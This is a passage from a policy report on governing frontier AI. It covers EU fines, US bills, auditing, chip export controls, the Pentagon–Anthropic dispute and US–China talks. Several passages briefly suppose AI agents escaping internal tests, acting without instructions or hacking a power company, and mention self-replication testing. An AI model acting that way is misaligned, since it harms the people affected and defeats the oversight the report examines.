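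China's experience shows that a government can review a large number of services before release, but it is weaker evidence that such a review would catch a dangerous frontier model. The tests mainly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, and a pass mark of 90% makes sense only if no single bad answer would be catastrophic. A model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon once in a thousand questions could pass, even though it would be far too dangerous.

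The 2023 measures also exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The filing regime would therefore not cover a model that escaped from an internal test, and the EU's rules may not either. Once a service is public, officials can order corrections or suspend it, and cybersecurity and data laws provide for fines.

### What the penalties deter

Under the EU's 3% limit, a hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The €15 million alternative, which RANE's *Brussels to gain enforcement powers over most capable AI models* (2026) puts at about $17 million, would not affect the maximum fine for a firm this large.

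| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time the firm takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, breach of the rules for general-purpose models | $600 million | 11 days |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| California, or New York's first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |

The EU can impose larger fines for practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images. The limit for these is 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For this firm that would be $1.4 billion, but the lower limit applies to the duties that concern catastrophic risk.

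A company that thinks only about money will compare the fine, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, with what it saves by breaking the rule. Suppose skipping safety tests would save $50 million. If the company expects the maximum fine of $600 million, it will run the tests if it thinks the chance of being fined is above 8.3%. If it expects the Commission to impose only a third of the maximum, the chance has to be above 25%. A single $1 million penalty would not change the decision even if the company were certain to pay it.

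State penalties can add up because each violation counts separately, but matching the EU fine would take 600 violations at California's maximum. These laws probably influence large developers in other ways, since a lawsuit by an attorney general brings bad publicity, exposes internal documents, and may encourage private claims.

#### The cost of a delay

A developer that breaks a rule often does so to release a model sooner, so the cost of waiting matters as much as the cost of testing. One month's revenue at this firm is $1.7 billion, but a month's delay would cost it much less because customers would keep paying for the older models. The delay would affect only the new model's extra revenue, some of which the firm would still earn later.

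Suppose the new model would raise monthly revenue by 10%, or about $170 million, and half of those sales are postponed rather than lost. The delay then costs about $85 million. It could cost more if a competitor released a similar model first and kept the customers, or less if the firm had too few chips to serve many new users anyway.

With these numbers, the company would gain $85 million by breaking a rule that delays it by a month. A guaranteed fine of $600 million would easily outweigh that gain, but a one-in-ten chance of that fine would not, because the expected fine would be only $60 million.

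#### Why a market restriction can be worse than a fine

Suppose a quarter of the firm's revenue, or about $420 million a month, comes from the EU. If the Commission took all the firm's models off the market, the firm would lose more than the maximum fine of $600 million in about six weeks. Restricting only the newest model would cost the firm less. If that model brought in a fifth of EU revenue and no customer switched to an older one, the loss would exceed the maximum fine after about seven months.

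The total has no fixed limit, which gives the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly. Business customers may also move to a competitor and stay there. A fine, by contrast, comes at the end of a long case, and the developer can set money aside for it.

But the Commission may hesitate to use the stronger power, because withdrawing a model would hurt European hospitals and businesses that had built services on it, most of which would have done nothing wrong. A developer that expects officials to back down won't be deterred. A threatened restriction is more believable if it applies to one model or one dangerous function and comes with clear conditions for lifting it.

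### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding".

Speed is the best argument for this approach. The companies promised to appoint auditors within about three months of signing, whereas the EU took more than five years from proposing a law to gaining the power to fine these developers. Companies can also change a voluntary standard as soon as engineers find a better way to control agents, while a legislature may leave an outdated test in force for years.

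A voluntary promise can also have some legal force. If a company told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the claim as deceptive. This works only for specific public statements, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

The best argument for a mandatory rule is that competition can discourage testing. A developer may want to spend another month on tests but fear that a rival will use the time to take its customers. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen sees a clear danger that companies under this pressure will release products they haven't tested enough. If every developer has to wait, none of them gains by being careless. The accord can't ensure this, because signatories can leave when waiting starts to lose them customers, and it doesn't bind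 developers that never signed.

The accord is still useful while Congress decides what to do. It should produce audit reports, and lawmakers could learn from them which controls an auditor can check and which exist only in writing.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after a substantial modification. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The Commerce Department would write the regulations.

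The NSA would have 30 days to check a model for serious cyber capabilities and for the ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It could extend this once by 30 days. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

The bill would therefore close several gaps in the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. Gottheimer mainly argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, and adds that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's part. This is persuasive for weapons risks, because testers have to judge them against classified information.

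Opponents can fairly reply that a compulsory review would delay every covered model to catch a few. A full 60-day delay would cost the invented firm about $170 million on the assumptions above. Users would also wait longer for improvements, including better tools for defending networks. Foreign customers may be uneasy about buying a model that an American intelligence agency has examined and asked the developer to change.

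The automatic release has the same weakness as the one De Mooy suggests, because the models that are hardest to review are the most likely to be released unreviewed, especially if several developers submit models in the same month. But it gives the government a strong reason to staff the review properly. Congress could keep the deadline and let the NSA ask a judge for a short extension when it has evidence of a specific danger.

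Like other reviews tied to release, this one would miss models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act would cover more of a company's internal work.

### The FRONTIER Act and the states

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its main requirements as incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the Homeland Security Secretary under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Commerce Secretary could act before an incident occurs.

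The sponsors disagree about how far the bill should override state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override weaker state laws but let states keep stricter ones. She had not released a full text. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

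The case for a single national rule is strongest where states want the same information in different forms. A developer could already face frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. During an incident, its engineers might have to work through several definitions and deadlines when they should be containing the problem. One state could also in effect set rules for the whole country, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. Obernolte's supporters can reasonably argue that Congress should set those rules because it answers to voters in every state.

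Trahan's side can point out that the states acted while Congress was debating. If a federal law blocks new state duties and then goes out of date, nobody can fill the gap until Congress acts again. State attorneys general are also a safeguard against a federal agency that doesn't enforce its own rules. Representative Ted Lieu, who is drafting a testing and audit bill, accepts that federal rules could replace some state ones but would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling.

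Congress could settle much of the conflict over paperwork separately by setting one definition of an incident and one reporting form that every state has to accept. States could still add duties and bring cases. This would not satisfy companies whose real objection is to stricter rules.

Trahan's version would add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has similarly proposed requiring firms to disclose AI's role in developing new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Trahan's audits would have to examine work inside the company long before there is a product to test.

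Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when the session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Trahan's version, but President Trump could still veto it.

### Private auditors and delegated inspection

The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act both depend on outside auditors, and the EU can appoint outside experts, mainly because governments are short of technical staff.

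American aviation shows both why governments delegate inspection and how delegation can fail. The FAA has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more FAA employees and $1.8 billion. The manufacturers' employees also often knew the aircraft better than government inspectors did.

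Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. A House Transportation Committee investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, and that the FAA had not overseen the company well enough. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure. Congress tightened the certification system in 2020, in part by giving the FAA more control over who does this work.

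An outside AI auditor would be more independent than those Boeing employees, because the developer wouldn't control the auditor's salary or promotions. But an audit firm that the developer chooses still wants to be hired again, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, losing one client could cost the firm a large share of its business.

The auditor also depends on the developer for information. If the developer doesn't mention that it has given an agent new permissions, an honest auditor may approve controls that no longer fit the system. Boeing's regulator had much the same problem when it assessed the software without knowing how powerful it had become.

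Several rules would reduce these risks:

- A public body should assign the auditor, much as in the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes. The developers could pay through a common fee.
- The auditor should send its findings to the agency at the same time as to the company's board, so that managers can't soften them first.
- Government staff should repeat part of each audit, choosing the part themselves and without telling the auditor in advance.
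- The agency should keep the decisions about new or catastrophic risks, for which no settled standard exists.

The EU's rules come close to this model, since the Commission appoints experts for a particular evaluation and checks their recent contracts. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors, so these audits deserve less trust unless officials can see the full reports and speak to the people who wrote them.

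These rules limit how much a government can save by delegating, because the agency still needs its own specialists to check the audits. But an auditor can do the routine work of examining logs, access controls and incident records, which would free those specialists to work on the models that worry them most.

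## Using chips, market access and public contracts as leverage

A government can fine a developer only if the developer is within its jurisdiction and has broken a rule. It can influence other developers by withholding something they need, as the United States did in 2025 and 2026 with advanced chips, access to its market and Pentagon contracts.

### When withholding something works

Withholding something is likely to change another party's conduct if:

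- the other party needs it;
- the other party can't easily replace it;
- the holder can control who gets it;
- the other party believes it will get the thing back if it complies.

Governments easily neglect the last condition. If a company expects a restriction to stay in place whatever it does, the restriction gives it no incentive to comply.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why some states have far more of this power than others. Global networks such as payment systems tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hubs that already have the most users. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut users off (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, it also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub this way.

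Even states with this power often fail to change a rival's policy. In the best-known count, the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34% of 204 episodes, and in about half of the episodes with modest aims. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes that Hufbauer's team had counted among 115 cases in an earlier edition, and accepted only five. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

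Both counts may understate how well threats work. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that a target that is going to give in usually does so before sanctions are imposed, so studies of imposed sanctions mostly examine targets that were unwilling to give in. By any of these accounts, though, a limited request is more likely to succeed than a large one. A government might accept an inspection for access to chips, but it is unlikely to give up frontier AI for it.

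### How well chips meet the conditions

Chinese companies want American chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, suppliers sought permission to ship them 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of the best Chinese alternatives, as increasingly serviceable but still behind Nvidia in performance.

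Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. American export rules still apply to chips made there, because the rules cover certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Controlling who uses the chips is harder, because a buyer can resell them, or keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a company in China.

It is unclear whether China would get the chips back by complying, because American officials disagree about what the controls are for. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a permit, and in July it promised to grant the permits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the restriction "a negotiating chip" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Many members of Congress, however, want the controls to be permanent.

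Permanently restricting Chinese developers' access to chips limits how many large models they can train, whatever Beijing decides. But a government can only bargain with a restriction it is prepared to lift, so it can't fully use the same restriction both to limit training and to bargain.

### The work of control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls on chips. Its licensing staff decide which buyers may have which chips, and on what conditions. Enforcement agents check that buyers exist, that the chips are where buyers say they are, and that nobody has resold them. They also trace payments and shipping records through intermediaries, which may be shell companies set up for a single deal.

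Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for fiscal 2026, with 25 officials stationed overseas (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He called the unit overburdened, with more cases and leads than it could handle.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
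| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |

*BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the figures for the whole bureau. Fiscal 2027 began in October under a stopgap funding law, which normally holds agencies at the previous year's level, so in late November the bureau was probably still waiting for the increase.

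The chips that Commerce approved for China by May 2026 would fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers, or 4,400 for every official abroad. Those officials also have to cover the rest of the world and every other controlled product.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than twice the enforcement unit's current budget. But a few large cases account for much of the money. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million in one settlement. Fines also work best on established companies, which stay in business and pay, whereas the people behind a shell company can abandon it.

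More money would not fix every problem. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but also found that the bureau needed long-term workforce planning.

### Rented computing abroad

For years Chinese developers could avoid the controls by renting restricted chips in another country. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later.

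The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives each a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch calculated a similar figure of 750.

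That is about one-twentieth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The rule adds up chips across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but could run many copies of a finished one.

The bureau relies on suppliers and data centres to do most of the checking. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide the information, the exporter must presume that the prohibited use will occur, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers chips already abroad. Operators that serve restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

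Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies are exempt in those five countries if they report regularly. Officials therefore avoid processing many routine applications, but they depend on the companies' reports.

The rule may not survive a court challenge because, like the June letter to Anthropic, it raises doubt about whether the government has authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported a bill to grant that authority, which a data-centre company could cite as evidence that the authority didn't exist. The government would answer that it is regulating the use of an exported chip, which is a stronger position than it had in June.

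### The H200 licences

The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but can still train modern AI models. The dates below come from Lau and colleagues, Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) and South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*.

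| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee for the US government |
| January 2026 | Commerce replaces its presumption of denial with case-by-case review |
| 24 February | A Commerce official tells Congress that Nvidia has sold no H200s to China |
| 11 May | Commerce has approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips; none has shipped |
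| 14 July | Kessler tells Congress that Nvidia has shipped "very few" |
| 19 November | A House committee publishes the licensing records; Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |

The US Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to China, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. That was about 26% of the chips that companies had asked to ship. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, accounted for 272,000, or 31% of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious national security review. Commerce replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements, and Nvidia described the conditions as strict.

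The records don't show why so few chips reached China. The American terms were burdensome, since each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection. Beijing may also have held its companies back from buying. After the December decision, Chinese officials considered limiting imports and requiring buyers to show they were also investing in Chinese chips, according to people who spoke to The Information.

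If Beijing did hold them back, the offer gave Washington less leverage than the 3.4 million requests suggest. Tencent may badly want H200s, but China's government decides whether to make concessions for them, and it also wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers.

The reported conditions covered inspection, fees and national security. A government worried about dangerous AI could also require chip buyers to accept safety tests of the models they train. It would have to check compliance, which is harder than counting chips at a port.

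### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and a large Nvidia customer, shows how slowly chip export controls can work. American authorities suspected it of diverting restricted chips to China and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

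The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation in late 2025. A New York Times investigation, which Lau and colleagues summarise, found that the handover came after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the Commerce agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. By then Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about 17 months. The listing came only after press reports that US intelligence officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for China, and after Bessent publicly complained about the delay.

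One of the six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which had lent money to Megaspeed through a Malaysian company. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

The listing's practical effect is disputed. Commerce left out the Footnote 4 designation, which would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods. McGuire argues that the listing will do almost nothing without it, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. For those chips, the listing means that officials will review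 license applications with a presumption of denial. The missing designation probably matters more for weaker chips.

Delaying a listing can be justified because a listing warns suspects, who may then destroy records or move chips. That argument was fairly weak after June 2025, since Megaspeed would have noticed that its main supplier had stopped selling to it. One sensitive case also doesn't explain why Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026. During that time the government also held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

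### One department with several aims

The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American exports. Under the H200 terms, the government earns money from sales that the department is supposed to scrutinise. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also investigates imports for the President's tariffs, and asked for another $20 million for that work in fiscal 2027. The same officials can therefore help Nvidia sell, stop it from selling to the wrong buyer, and put trade pressure on the buyer's government.

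At the July hearing, critics in both parties saw the freeze on the Entity List as a sign that enforcement had given way to trade diplomacy with Beijing, according to Legis1 (2026). As part of its trade truce with China, the administration had also suspended a rule extending the list to companies' affiliates. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga brought up guidance from May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

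Kessler can point to the higher penalties as evidence of tougher enforcement, even though Commerce did not list DeepSeek. Three of the large cases he cited were against Applied Materials, the design-software company Cadence and the German manufacturer Bosch. Commerce could fine these companies for past sales without much risk to its talks with Beijing, whereas listing DeepSeek would have directly challenged China. This pattern suggests that trade aims influenced whom the department pursued, but it doesn't prove it, because outsiders can't see the cases officials dropped.

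The rule on rented computing is stronger evidence of a split. The bureau announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale reads the statement as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Moving export controls to a security agency would remove the commercial conflict but lose some of Commerce's knowledge of industry. A smaller reform is to ensure that other departments can challenge Commerce's decisions. The GAO recommended that Commerce share all relevant information with the agencies that review licence applications and consult them before changing licence conditions, and Commerce agreed. Neither step would help much if the President had already decided, as Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged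 he had on the H200 in a letter to Commerce published by Meeks's office.

### Chip-location checks and the defence bill

Timing a chip's reply to a trusted server can help to prove where the chip is. The server sends a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

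A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its signal, but can't speed the signal up to make the chip seem closer. To evade the check, the smuggler would have to steal the key or disconnect the chip. A chip that stops responding may be in China or may be broken, so someone still has to visit the data centre. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, so a server in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

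Nvidia announced in November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. The checks could start sooner than a legal requirement, but Nvidia would choose which customers to check and what to do about a suspicious result.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported advanced chips. At the end of November, lawmakers were discussing whether to attach parts of it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They were also considering provisions from other chip bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act.

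Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after President Trump approved H200 chip exports. The bill would have required notice to Congress before companies sold adversaries chips at least as capable as the H20, similar to the notice given for arms sales (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

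The version circulating in November goes further and would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, but Congress had not agreed a final text by 1 December.

The original bill would have let the President offer chips in a negotiation, subject to Congress. A permanent ban would leave him much less to offer, but it would assure allies and chip companies that Washington wouldn't trade the controls away.

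### Access to the American market

A government can also set conditions on access to its market. The EU can take a model off its market, which gives it leverage over any developer with many European customers but not over one with none.

The United States has used this kind of leverage on carmakers. From model year 2027, passenger cars sold there can't contain software from "foreign adversary" countries, and a ban on connected hardware follows in 2030. Kessler told Congress that several companies had already decided to remove the technology from their American cars. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because all the conditions for leverage are present: carmakers need American customers, officials can stop the sale of a car, and a company that changes its suppliers knows it will keep its access to the market.

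AI services would be harder to control this way. A developer can serve users over the internet without an office or a warehouse in the country, and people can download an open-weight model from abroad.

Market access can also put pressure on governments. Under the November rule, the US Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls and may restrict imports from them. Malaysia depends far more on exports to the United States than on any one data centre, so the threat could persuade it to inspect data centres that American officials can't enter. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their electricity use.

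### Public contracts and the Pentagon dispute

Buying AI gives a government leverage over domestic developers. The government can make sharing test results or reporting incidents a condition of the contract. This is quicker than passing a law, but it affects only companies that want government contracts.

The Pentagon used its contracts to seek fewer restrictions on AI. In July 2025 it announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It then spent months negotiating with Anthropic over the limits the company places on the use of its Claude models, particularly for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

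Both positions are defensible. Elected officials answer for military operations, and commanders need to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool they rely on. But a company may also refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the law may not yet cover the surveillance that AI makes possible.

When Anthropic kept its limits, the government did more than end a contract. Besides the Defense Production Act threat and the supply-chain label, Trump ordered every federal agency in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology, which cut it off from civilian agencies too. In federal procurement law, "supply-chain risk" means the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, so the term poorly describes a company that openly states what it won't do. A company given this label can also lose private customers, because firms that work for the Pentagon may have to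 avoid its products.

Anthropic's court case over the label was still going on in November. The pressure probably failed because a contract of up to $200 million is small compared with a leading developer's commercial sales, and because Anthropic had made its limits part of its public reputation. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reported that the Pentagon announced agreements in May with major technology companies to use commercial AI on classified networks. These alternatives protected the military against losing Claude, but they didn't make Anthropic give way.

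Other developers may have drawn a different lesson from the dispute. A company that depends more on federal contracts might remove its own limits before being threatened. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, so the dispute could have had more influence than its direct result suggests.

### Substitution

Critics argue that chip controls push China to build its own chips sooner. Chinese companies stepped up their work on AI chips after the first American restrictions in 2022, and Nvidia lost its entire share of the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a "failure" that had helped Huawei. He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but his reasoning is sound, because a company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from its Chinese rivals instead.

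Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, citing its *Made in China 2025* plan from 2015. Beijing's reaction to the H200 offer strengthens their argument, because officials considered making buyers invest in Chinese chips even when better American ones were available. If the Chinese government insisted on substitution anyway, selling American chips to China would slow it only a little.

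The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers and money, but did not start their effort. How much time the controls gained depends largely on whether those chipmakers can manufacture advanced chips in quantity. That is why the Institute for Progress recommends tighter American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment as well as on chips.

### Leverage that is spent once used

A threat loses much of its force once a government carries it out. The other side has already suffered the loss and begun to adapt, so it has less reason to concede. Farrell and Newman expected states to look for ways around a hub once someone had used it against them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits this pattern. After the order to federal agencies and the supply-chain label, the government had little business left to withhold from the company.

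Chips provide leverage for longer than a single contract does, because Nvidia keeps producing new generations. The US government could offer the H200 while holding back Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips. It can also lift a restriction after imposing it, as it did with the H20.

Frequent reversals also weaken the leverage that chip exports provide. Between April and December 2025 the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again and then approved the much stronger H200. Within a year Congress was considering a permanent ban. A Chinese company planning a data centre for the next five years can't rely on such a supply, and might sensibly buy slower Chinese chips even while Nvidia's are available. Washington could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the conditions a buyer must meet to keep its licence, and by not changing them for buyers that comply.

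## Negotiating and checking agreements with other states

Chips and contracts give a government influence over companies, but less over a rival state determined to build its own AI. To protect themselves from a danger that crosses borders, the United States and China have to negotiate, and each needs a way to check whether the other is keeping its promises.

### Four kinds of agreement

AI agreements can range from an emergency telephone line to a limit on what either country may build. They generally get harder as each side has to reveal more.

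| Agreement | What both sides need | What each must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis channel | Duty officers who can speak for the government, interpreters, and technical staff on call | That a serious incident is under way, and whether it was deliberate |
| Exchange of incident information | A domestic reporting system, a shared definition of an incident, and an office that removes secrets | What failed, and therefore some weaknesses in its companies' controls |
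| Joint testing | Testing agencies, secure computers and an agreed method | Test methods, results and perhaps access to a model |
| Mutual limits on development | Legal power over developers and data centres, inspectors, and a body to settle disputes | Where its data centres are, how many chips they hold and roughly what the chips are doing |

A crisis channel is the easiest measure to set up, but it is useless if the other state doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

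The message also has to be believable. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. A denial would prove little, because a real attacker would deny it too. The US government would do better to send the network addresses the agents were using and instructions for blocking them, which Chinese engineers could check within hours.

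A government must learn of incidents at home before it can exchange information about them with other states. In November 2026 the United States still had no general federal law that required developers to report incidents. The United States and China also classify incidents differently. China's guidelines sort them by type and severity, while the American term "control incident" depends on whether the agent acted without instructions. If an agent left a test and attacked a website, the United States might record a control incident and China an ordinary cyberattack. A short common form could avoid this problem by covering only what the system did, whom it affected and how to stop it.

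Beyond its rules on chatbots, China has testing work that joint testing could build on. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. For biological risks, it recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two public tests that American researchers helped create. The American and Chinese governments could compare results on such public tests without revealing their secret ones. A Chinese government-affiliated institute has also tested 15 code-writing models and judged two of them high-risk. However, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

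States seem unlikely to agree to mutual limits on AI soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### The US–China dialogue

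American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. The current dialogue began in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade-consultation mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

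On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a permanent dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. China published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They match closely, except that the next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

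The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed on that term, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", but it did not adopt that wording. The difference is mostly cosmetic, since both terms mean AI in general, but a Chinese official could withhold a warning about an ordinary system if they took the American term to cover only the most advanced ones.

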